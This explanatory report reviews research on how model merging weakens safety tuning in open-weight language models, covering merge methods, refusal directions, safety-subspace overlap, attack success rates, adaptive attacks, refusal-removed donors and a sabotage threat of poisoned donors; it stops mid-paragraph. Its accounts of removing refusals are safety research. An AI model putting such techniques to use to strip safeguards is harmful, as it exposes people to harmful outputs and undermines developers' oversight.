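# Model merging and the loss of safety tuning in open-weight AI models: evidence and defences

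## What model merging is and what safety tuning adds to a model

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, usually with no further training. Developers use it to give a language model a new skill, such as mathematics or programming, by doing arithmetic on publicly available weights. Safety tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the same weights that a merge changes, so a merge can weaken it. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured effects ranging from no loss of safety to roughly a tripling of the share of harmful requests a model answered, depending on which models they combined.

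### Weights, and what their release permits

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Its weights are the numbers that represent the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights step by step, and they largely determine what the model produces from a given input (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The models common in merging research have between half a billion and 405 billion weights, according to Song and Zheng's 2026 survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

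Most people use AI models without access to the weights. They send text to a company's service, which runs the model on the company's own computers and returns an answer. The company can filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model with a new version. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own examples, but the weights stay on the company's computers.

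Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish such models: broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way for the developer to withdraw access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. Researchers depend on the first three to study models closely, as do people who want to adapt a model to a small language or keep sensitive data on their own premises. A developer may ship a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch it off. The holder can also alter any safeguards trained into the weights themselves.

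A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot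 reverse that decision.

### From pretrained model to safety-tuned model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of text and running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it does not consistently answer questions helpfully or decline to answer any.

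The model learns those habits through further training, which takes far less compute than the first stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety tuning applies these techniques to harmful requests, using examples of refusals and rewarding the model for declining.

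Safety tuning changes the values of a model's weights without adding weights or layers. It also leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. A safety-tuned model that refuses to explain something may therefore still contain the information.

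### The merging formula

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights from one set of values to another, and subtraction recovers the move. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this difference a task vector. For a donor model, which is a fine-tuned model that someone wants to merge into another:

task vector (τ) = donor's weights − weights of the model it was fine-tuned from

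The subtraction runs weight by weight, so a task vector is a list of numbers exactly as long as the model's own. A merge then adds one or more of these lists to a starting model:

merged weights = starting model's weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ is a merge coefficient, which sets how strongly the merge applies one donor's changes. At zero, the donor contributes nothing. If the only donor was fine-tuned from the starting model, a coefficient of one reproduces that donor.

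Ilharco and colleagues wrote the formula with the pretrained model as the starting point. Ma and colleagues start from a safety-tuned model, which matches the practice they describe, where a user adds specialist skills to a finished, well-behaved model. If the starting model is only pretrained, any refusals in the merged model have to come from the donors, whereas a safety-tuned model already has refusals and the open question is how many remain after the merge.

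The named merging methods differ in how they treat the task vectors before adding them up. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.56 in a mathematics donor and 0.46 in a programming donor, the two task vectors hold +0.06 and −0.04 at that position.

**Averaging** takes the mean of the models' weights, here 0.51 for the two donors. Each model counts equally unless the user sets other proportions.

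**Task arithmetic** applies the formula as it stands. With both coefficients at one, the weight becomes 0.52.

**TIES** is meant to stop donors' changes from cancelling each other out. It discards each donor's smallest changes, checks whether the remaining changes to each weight are mainly up or mainly down, and averages only those in the main direction. In the example, the upward change is larger, so TIES drops the downward one and the weight becomes 0.56.

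**DARE**, short for "drop and rescale", deletes a random share of each donor's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half, it doubles the rest, so the mathematics donor's +0.06 becomes either zero or +0.12. The method relies on the changes from fine-tuning being redundant enough that a random sample of them preserves most of the skill.

**SLERP**, or spherical linear interpolation, blends the weights of two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Straight averaging tends to shrink the overall size of the weights when the two sets point in different directions, and the arc avoids that.

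### Why the models must match, and why people merge them

All of this arithmetic combines weights that hold the same position in each model, so the models need identical architectures, with the same layers, of the same sizes, in the same order.

Identical architecture is still not enough. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, and shuffling them, with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks trained separately from scratch will generally have settled on different orders, and averaging them blends units that do unrelated jobs. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model inherit a common order, and they also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the error (or "loss") of the average of two models θ₁ and θ₂ exceeds the mean of their separate errors by at most

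(L / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L measures how sharply the slope of the error can change and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halve the distance and the worst case shrinks to a quarter. The bound concerns whatever error one chooses to measure, though, and a merge that keeps a model fluent and good at mathematics can still cost it refusals if nobody measured those.

The main attraction of merging is that it takes few resources. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Crisostomi (2026), describes it as needing no additional training data and little or no optimisation. The merged model also takes no more compute to run than any one of the models it combines, whereas running several specialist models side by side multiplies the compute needed.

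Ma and colleagues put the number of merges on public hosting sites in the tens of thousands, which is a small share of the models available. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest such site, and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. But Horwitz and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that merged language models are often more popular than their parents, and that models descended from them get about 30% more downloads than the descendants of comparable unmerged models. They also found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, so any count of merges is probably too low.

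The benefits of merging are inconsistent. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four open-weight models, combining varying subsets of twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat the starting model across sixteen benchmarks, and the average gain was generally below one percentage point. The study tested whether merging miscellaneous fine-tuned models improves a model overall, which is harder than transferring one particular skill.

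### Accident, choice and sabotage

A merged model can lose refusals in three quite different situations, and the published evidence often runs them together.

Merging can weaken a model's safety by accident. A user who adds a mathematics or medical donor model for its skill may never find out that the merged model is less safe. Tse and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary fine-tuning, where training on common, harmless datasets has weakened safeguards without anyone intending it.

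A user can also merge models deliberately to lose refusals. Public sites host refusal-removed models, which somebody has altered so that they rarely refuse, and a user can pick one as a donor for that reason. This user would see a merging method that preserved refusals as defective.

The last is sabotage, in which someone publishes a donor model that looks ordinary but is designed to damage the safety of any model that others merge it into.

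The experiments by Ma and colleagues show how easily the first two kinds of user can be confused. They set out to study a well-meaning user who wants to add a skill, but half of their 120 merged models used a donor with its refusals removed, and the other half used a harmless mathematics donor. An average over all 120 would describe neither kind of user. They also have in mind a user between these two, who merges a refusal-removed donor without knowing what it is because nobody labelled it. This is plausible, since few models on Hugging Face name their parents. A warning or a screening test would help this user, but a user who chose the donor deliberately would ignore both.

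### How researchers measure refusals

The usual measure of a model's safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. A rate of 20% on a list of 400 requests means 80 harmful answers.

Researchers often have thousands of answers to classify, so they use automated judges, which are language models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Ma and colleagues used two judges and counted an attack as successful only when both classified the answer as harmful. When they labelled 100 answers by hand, the two-judge rule matched the human labels 84% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge alone scored higher, at 0.78. The other scored 0.42, and its attack success rates were 10 to 40 points higher across the experiments. Comparing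 attack success rates from studies with different judges is therefore risky, because a gap of a few points may come from the judges alone.

The choice of requests matters at least as much. A static test gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests, each in one wording. It requires few resources and is easy to repeat, and most of the evidence on merging comes from such tests. In an adaptive test, the tester searches for wording that gets the particular model to comply, for instance by having a second language model rewrite a request until it succeeds.

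Static tests and adaptive attacks can give very different results, even before any merging. Ma and colleagues gave the same 50 requests to two safety-tuned models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On the static test, attack success rates were similar, at 24% for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Under an adaptive attack, Qwen's rate doubled to 48%, while Llama's rose only to 22%. Fifty requests is a small sample (the 95% interval for Qwen's 48% runs from 35% to 61%), but Qwen was also more vulnerable than Llama when merged versions of the models were tested with two other kinds of attack.

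An adaptive result depends on the attack and on how long the tester keeps trying. On a merged version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, one automated search with a small budget scored close to zero, while a set of six stock phrasings got harmful answers to 60% of requests when the most successful phrasing was counted for each. A low adaptive rate is therefore a lower bound, since a more persistent attacker might do better.

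A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the merge has broken the model. A model that can no longer follow instructions gives few harmful answers because it gives few useful answers of any kind. Ma and colleagues therefore report a score on school mathematics problems next to the safety figures, so that readers can tell a model that refuses harmful requests from one that no longer works.

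## Why combining weights can weaken refusals

The merging formula treats the weights behind refusals like any others. A donor weakens refusals if its task vector moves those weights far enough in the wrong direction. Most early evidence that refusals are easily weakened comes from fine-tuning. It applies to merging because a task vector contains every weight change that fine-tuning made to the donor, including any that damaged its refusals.

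### Early findings, 2023 to 2024

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two safety-tuned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests. The share of answers that got the worst rating from an automated judge rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second harmless dataset did slightly less damage to both. Merging in a donor model that was fine-tuned this way adds its loss of refusals along with its skill.

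In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in Meta's Llama 2 chat models matter to refusals but hardly at all to general ability. Disabling these weights removed most refusals and left general ability largely intact. Freezing them did little to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a model with no frozen weights failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, and one with two-thirds of its safety-critical weights frozen still failed to refuse 89%. These rates are not comparable with the 16.1% above, because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

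In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar concentration in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Refusal depended on roughly one direction in that activity. However, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as harmful content, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities, and found that each set had its own direction. The typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. *Minionese*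 (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

Safety tuning also acts mostly on the first words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the pretrained version of the model start each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to open a reply, and fine-tuning on harmful examples changes those opening words more than any others. Safety tuning's focus on the opening words seems to come from the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety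 Alignment* (2026) tested a newer method that suppressed harmful text nearly three times as strongly as standard training did, even 20 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) into a reply.

### How a small change can tip the balance

A little training can do a lot of damage to a model's safety tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rates rose from near zero to as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

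Guo and colleagues then measured the refusal and compliance signals at each layer of a model. Before fine-tuning, the refusal signal grew through the later layers and ended higher than the compliance signal. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher, and the refusal signal no longer decided the output. That would explain why a few safety examples restored refusals, and why a fixed refusal-style opening cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights.

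They also measured how sensitive the model's answers were to small changes in its weights. In one part of the final layer, fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times more sensitive, compared with 1.2 times for answers to the science questions. Random examples from the harmless data did about as much damage as the examples that conflicted most or least with safety tuning. This counts against the popular explanation that a few unusual examples pull directly against safety tuning.

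None of these experiments involved a merge, but they suggest that refusals can depend on a narrow margin between two competing signals. If so, a donor model could turn a refusal into compliance without changing much else.

### A toy example with two scores

Suppose that two numbers describe a model completely: a refusal score and a maths score. The starting model is at (1.0, 0), so it refuses reliably and knows no maths. Somebody fine-tunes it on maths, and the resulting donor is at (0.2, 1.0). Subtracting one from the other gives a task vector of (−0.8, +1.0). A merge with a coefficient of 0.5 then gives:

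(1.0, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.8, +1.0) = (0.6, 0.5)

The merged model has gained half the donor's maths skill and lost 40% of its refusal score. A higher coefficient adds more maths skill and lowers the refusal score further, in the same ratio.

A donor with a task vector of (0, +1.0) adds the same maths ability but leaves the refusal score at 1.0 whatever the coefficient. A user who wants maths ability has no reason to prefer either donor, and both would get the same score on a maths test.

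The merging method can also matter. Suppose a specialist was never safety-tuned: it started from a pretrained model at (0, 0) and ended at (0, 1.0). Its task vector is (0, +1.0), so adding it to the safety-tuned model at (1.0, 0) leaves refusals unchanged. But averaging the two models gives (0.5, 0.5), because the average includes the specialist's refusal score of 0.

The toy leaves out a good deal. In a real model no single weight stands for refusal, and behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give an approximation for small changes, assuming that the starting model already behaves exactly as its developer intended:

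damage to refusals ≈ ½ × ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ is the list of weight changes and F is a table of how sensitive refusals are to each combination of changes. In a merge with one donor, Δ is the coefficient times the task vector, so the damage grows with the square of the coefficient. Halving the coefficient cuts the damage to a quarter, compared with half in the toy example. The approximation is no longer accurate for larger changes, and Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which models held steady through several steps of fine-tuning and then failed abruptly.

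Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a donor's training can start at right angles to the directions that matter for refusals and still bend into them. The toy example leaves out this possibility, making it look as if a donor either has a refusal component from the outset or never acquires one. Early in training, the damage from this bending grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply it by sixteen. Any bending happens during the donor's own training, before the merge adds the finished task vector in a straight line.

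How much learning a given skill weakens refusals also depends on the model that learns it, so a maths donor has no fixed effect on refusals. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 100 school maths problems and had a judge rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B.

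### Measuring overlap with the safety subspace

To apply the toy example to a real model, we need some idea of which directions in its weights correspond to refusal. Ma and colleagues estimated these in SkillSafe-Bench, their benchmark of merged models, by comparing each starting model with a public version that had its refusals removed. In each layer, the two models' weights differ almost entirely along a few directions, which make up the safety subspace. They confirmed on one model that the leading direction matters far more to refusals than to maths or general knowledge.

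They then measured how much of each donor's task vector lies in that subspace:

overlap = (length of the part inside the subspace)² ÷ (length of the whole task vector)²

In the toy example, the safety subspace consists only of the refusal score. The first maths donor has an overlap of 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 1.0²), or 0.39, and the second has an overlap of zero. Squaring discards the sign, so overlap shows whether a donor acts on the refusal directions but not whether it strengthens or weakens refusals. An otherwise identical donor that raised the refusal score by 0.8 would also get 0.39.

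The real donors fell at the two extremes. The overlap was about 0.99 for refusal-removed donors on all three starting models. It was about 0.001 for maths donors and for donors trained on programming, medicine, finance and law, which Ma and colleagues tested on one starting model. The medical task vector was 78% as long as the difference that defines the subspace, so the skill donors' low overlap was not simply due to small weight changes.

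The 0.99 is high partly because the subspace comes from a refusal-removed model and the donor being tested was made by the same recipe. The number mostly reflects how concentrated that one edit is. In the same three models, eight directions per layer account for 99.2% to 99.4% of the difference between the original and its refusal-removed version.

The low figures are more informative, because the skill donors were not used to build the subspace. They are also close to what chance would give. A random change spreads evenly over all directions, so in a layer with 4,000 to 8,000 directions, any eight would account for 0.1% to 0.2% of it. By this measure, learning to program or answer medical questions has no particular connection with the directions that this kind of refusal removal uses.

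### Where the overlap measure fails

The measure misses donors that lost their refusals in some other way. Ma and colleagues computed the overlap for six public models whose publishers had tried to remove refusals from the same starting model, and tested how often each answered harmful requests before any merging. The starting model answered 20% of these requests.

| How the publisher removed refusals | Overlap | Harmful requests answered |
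|---|---|---|
| Same recipe as the reference model | 0.99 | 61% |
| Another recipe | 0.32 | 68% |
| Another recipe | 0.29 | 67% |
| Another recipe | 0.003 | 21% |
| Another recipe | 0.002 | 42% |
| Ordinary training on examples | 0.001 | 63% |

The donor in the last row is as unsafe as the one in the first, and merging it weakened refusals, yet its overlap is the same as a maths donor's. No overlap threshold would separate the dangerous models from the fourth one, whose removal barely worked. The second and fourth models are two versions from one publisher, but their overlaps differ by a factor of about a hundred. A harmless donor trained on general instructions also slightly weakened refusals, despite an overlap of only 0.034. A repair that Ma and colleagues built on this measure has the same limitation.

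The geometry also did not predict how much safety a merge would lose. Ma and colleagues fitted a model to the overlap and related measurements, then used it to predict the rise in adaptive attack success on a starting model they had left out. The predictions were no better than chance. But they had only three starting models and two kinds of donor, so they would have struggled to detect a relationship unless it was very strong.

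Models may have no complete safety subspace. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety tuning, or the wider training that includes it, had moved each model's weights. Changes along these directions had unusually strong effects, but they improved maths skill after training on maths and increased harmfulness after training on harmful answers. In another test, they trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed those directions from the resulting weight changes. This reduced both harmfulness and maths skill.

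This result is hard to reconcile with the small, separable set of weights that Wei and colleagues reported. Both results can hold if editing a few places is enough to disable refusals, even though the things refusals depend on are spread much more widely and shared with other abilities. The overlap measure would then detect one known way of breaking refusals and provide little information about other ways.

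### When refusals win

In one experiment, refusals survived a merge but the ability to grade medical requests by harmfulness did not. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful requests worded to get past safeguards. They then merged the two with equal weight, using four standard methods, including one that combines DARE with TIES.

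| Model | Requests graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading donor | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal donor | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

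All four merged models kept most of the refusals but graded less accurately than random guessing, which would score 25%. Every merged model also refused more harmless requests than the starting model did.

The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, with a similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. In every layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading one. Averaging halves both vectors, so this ratio stays the same. TIES favours the refusal donor more than averaging does. When the two donors change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change, which came from the refusal donor in 73.5% of those cases.

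The averaged model also shows how far real merges can depart from the toy example. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, the averaged model's results would be halfway between the donors', at about 39% for grading and 44% for refusals. The actual results were 12.7% for grading and 81.1% for refusals.

The size of the weight changes is probably not the whole explanation. The refusal donor had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading donor on 9,000, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal donor on 9,000 and merged again. Its largest weight changes became about 40 times rarer. With DARE-TIES, grading rose to 20.0% and refusals dropped to 29.2%, a reversal that a size-based explanation would predict. But with the other three methods, grading stayed at 10.5% or lower. The retrained donor also refused less often before merging (77.0% against 88.0%), which makes the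 comparison harder to interpret. A cleaner test would rescale the original task vectors to equal length before merging, which they left for later work. The study covers one small model and one pair of donors.

Merging does not inherently make a model less safe. The direction and size of the weight changes determine what survives, though nobody can yet reliably predict the result from measuring them. The same arithmetic can also make a model safer. Song and Zheng describe fine-tuning a model to show an unwanted bias, then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model to push it away from that bias. If merges in practice weaken refusals more often than they strengthen them, a likely reason is that people who train donor models for maths or medicine have little cause to strengthen refusals, so their donors tend to leave refusals alone or weaken them.

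## Merging experiments: how much safety is lost

On static tests, published merges cause anything from no measurable loss of safety to an increase of about 40 percentage points in harmful answers. Much of this variation comes from the donor model, since a donor that rarely refuses usually reduces safety far more than a maths specialist does. The outcome also depends on how strongly the merge applies the donor's changes, how well the starting model refused and, when a merge combines several task vectors, which method it uses.

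### The first measurements

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, ran what appear to be the first experiments on this question. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used an automated judge to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Their score is the share of safe replies, so higher is better, unlike an attack success rate.

The researchers merged Mistral-7B with MAmmoTH-2, a specialist in science and mathematics, and Llama-3-8B with OpenBioLLM, a biology specialist. In each pair, the general model was safety-tuned and the specialist refused much less often. For each merging method, they tried many settings and kept the merge with the highest accuracy in the specialist's subject.

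| Share of safe replies | Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Donor | 64.8% | 48.3% |
| Midpoint of the two | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Merged by TIES | 72.7% | 89.3% |
| Merged by DARE-TIES | 72.9% | 89.3% |
| Merged by SLERP | 75.1% | 82.3% |

Every merged model was less safe than its starting model. With TIES, unsafe replies rose from 8.5% to 27.3% for the Mistral pair and from 2.1% to 10.7% for the Llama pair. The Mistral merges were less safe than the midpoint between their parents, while the Llama merges were much safer than theirs, even though the Llama donor, OpenBioLLM, was the less safe of the two donors. The midpoint is only a rough benchmark, because the search could weight the two models unequally. A merge that gave OpenBioLLM less weight would keep more refusals for that reason alone.

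A user who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The Mistral merge made with TIES scored 53.7% on science questions, above both MAmmoTH-2 (53.1%) and Mistral (49.6%). The Llama merge also beat both of its parents on biology questions.

Part of the loss may come from how Hammoud and colleagues defined a task vector. They subtracted the starting model's weights from the specialist's, regardless of which model the specialist was trained from. If a specialist never went through the starting model's safety tuning, adding that difference removes some of that tuning, as averaging did in the toy example with two scores.

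The losses grew when an automatic search chose the merge settings. The search looked for settings that best reproduced a set of questions and answers in the specialists' subjects, and the set contained no refusals. For the Mistral pair, safe replies fell to 61.6% with TIES, lower than MAmmoTH-2 alone. When Hammoud and colleagues added a third model, WizardMath, the automatically tuned merges gave safe replies to only 49.1% of the prompts with TIES and 48.3% with DARE-TIES, compared with 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% for the three parents.

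The manual search over the same three models, using TIES, produced a merge with 76.5% safe replies and higher accuracy on both reasoning tests, so these merges did not gain skill by losing safety. Part of the problem seems to have been that the specialist models wrote the tuning questions. When Hammoud and colleagues used real exam questions for the Llama pair, safe replies rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, even though the tuning data still contained no examples of refusals.

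The absolute rates may overstate the danger. Ma and colleagues compared a later version of the judge with human labels and found that it flagged too many answers as harmful.

### 120 merged models

Hammoud and colleagues used donors with both a new skill and weak refusals, so their experiments cannot separate the effects of the two. Ma and colleagues tested them separately in SkillSafe-Bench, with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 as starting models. For each model, they trained one donor on harmless maths problems and used a public version of the model with refusals removed as the other.

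They merged one donor at a time, using four methods (task arithmetic, averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five merge coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. Each of the 120 resulting models received 400 harmful requests in fixed wording. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four methods.

| Starting model | Before merging | Donor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
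| Qwen | 20% | Maths | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen | 20% | Refusal-removed | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama | 17% | Maths | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama | 17% | Refusal-removed | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral | 48% | Maths | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Mistral | 48% | Refusal-removed | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

The largest increases, from 20% to 61% on Qwen and from 17% to 54% on Llama, are in the last column, where the coefficient is one. At that setting task arithmetic reproduces the donor, so these figures describe the donors more than any blend. The middle columns are more informative about merging. At a coefficient of 0.6, the rates were 47% on Qwen and 30% on Llama.

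Merging in a refusal-removed donor at a coefficient of 0.2 did little damage, raising the rate by 6 points on Qwen and 2 on Llama. Llama's rate then rose faster as the coefficient increased, with the step from 0.8 to 1.0 adding 15 points. The approximation by Springer and colleagues, in which damage grows with the square of the coefficient, predicts this kind of acceleration. Qwen's rate rose fastest in the middle of the range and levelled off as it approached the donor's rate.

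The maths donor appears to have made Qwen and Llama safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of this to a judging error. Some of the harmful requests ask for copyrighted text. The benchmark that supplied them normally checks for word-for-word copying, but Ma and colleagues had their two judges score these answers like any others. When they later ran the copying check on a sample of requests, for the starting models and the maths merges, it flagged none of the answers, whereas the judges had flagged 21%. The maths donor probably left refusals on these two models roughly unchanged.

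On Mistral, the maths donor raised the attack success rate by up to 17 points. At coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8, it reduced safety more than the refusal-removed donor did. Ma and colleagues conclude that almost any change in the weights can undo weak safety tuning. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one weakly tuned model. The last column also shows that the maths donor was itself much less safe than Mistral. Most of the loss therefore occurred during the donor's maths training and was carried into the merged model.

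Other donors filled in the picture on Qwen, all by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6:

| Donor merged into Qwen | Donor alone | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | not reported | 24% |
| General instructions | not reported | 28% |
| Refusal-removed, used in the main experiment | 61% | 46% |
| Refusal-removed by training on examples | 63% | 47% |
| Refusal-removed by another recipe | 68% | 62% |

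A harmless donor trained on general instructions raised the rate by 8 points, compared with 4 for the programming donor, a difference that could be due to chance. The refusal-removed donors had similar rates on their own, between 61% and 68%, but the last one passed on much more of its harmfulness than the other two. Testing a donor before a merge therefore gives a useful warning but not a precise forecast.

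### Why the merging method made no difference

Ma and colleagues found that the four methods in their grid differed by at most 3.5 points at every setting. They conclude that the loss of safety comes from the donor's task vector, not the merging algorithm.

The design of the experiment made this result likely. The methods differ mainly in how they combine several donors, and every merge in the grid had just one. With one donor, a weighted average of two models has the same formula as task arithmetic. TIES has no conflicts between donors to resolve, and DARE deletes some of the donor's changes but enlarges the others, so the effects roughly balance out.

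Merging two donors gives a different result. *ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combined safety-tuned models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It used the pretrained model as the starting point for task arithmetic. The table gives attack success rates as scored by a single automated judge.

| Model family | Safety donor | Reasoning donor | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
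|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 46% | 31% | 40% | 2% (broken) | 0% (broken) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 30% | 4% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 21% | 10% | 9% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 26% | 6% | 11% | 46% | 6% |

Merging the same two 32-billion-weight donors produced a model that answered 6% of harmful requests with one method and 46% with another. At both 14 and 32 billion weights, the TIES merge answered far more harmful requests than either donor. These TIES merges were still working models and solved 80% and 92% of a set of school maths problems.

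One possible explanation is that TIES discards most of each donor's changes without enlarging the rest, whereas DARE compensates for what it deletes. When the merge starts from a pretrained model that does not refuse requests, TIES might therefore restore too little of the safety tuning. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The two lowest rates in the table come from broken models. The TIES and DARE merges with 7 billion weights solved fewer than 1% of the school maths problems and often produced gibberish. The Llama merge with DARE also failed nearly all of these problems, but it answered most of the science questions correctly, so its 4% rate is hard to interpret.

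The exact figures may not be reliable. Yang and colleagues ran these merges as baselines for their own new method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for each. Some scores in their tables also repeat suspiciously. At 7 billion weights, merges with a safety donor and merges with a medical donor have identical scores, to two decimal places, on several tests of skill. The safety rates above are not among the repeated figures, but the repetition makes errors elsewhere more likely. Even so, the gap between 6% and 46% is large enough to suggest that the merging method can matter a great deal when donors compete.

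### Results under attack

Before merging, Qwen was much easier to attack than Llama, although their rates in the static test were similar. Ma and colleagues found the same after merging. On the same sample of 50 requests, Qwen's maths merges answered 28% to 38% under an automated search, compared with 10% to 24% in the static test. Llama's never answered more than 12%. When the search ran five times as long on one maths merge of each model, Qwen's rate reached 40% and Llama's stayed at 12%.

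An attack with stock phrasings was stronger against both models, succeeding on 66% to 76% of requests to Qwen's maths merges and 22% to 24% of requests to Llama's.

Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap between static and adaptive results if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap averaged 20 points on Qwen, 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral, which already answered most requests without an attack. They dropped the general claim and concluded that a low static rate does not predict how well a model will resist attack.

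Merging may cause this weakness, or the starting model may already have had it. Four of the starting models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, have results for the stock phrasings both before and after merging.

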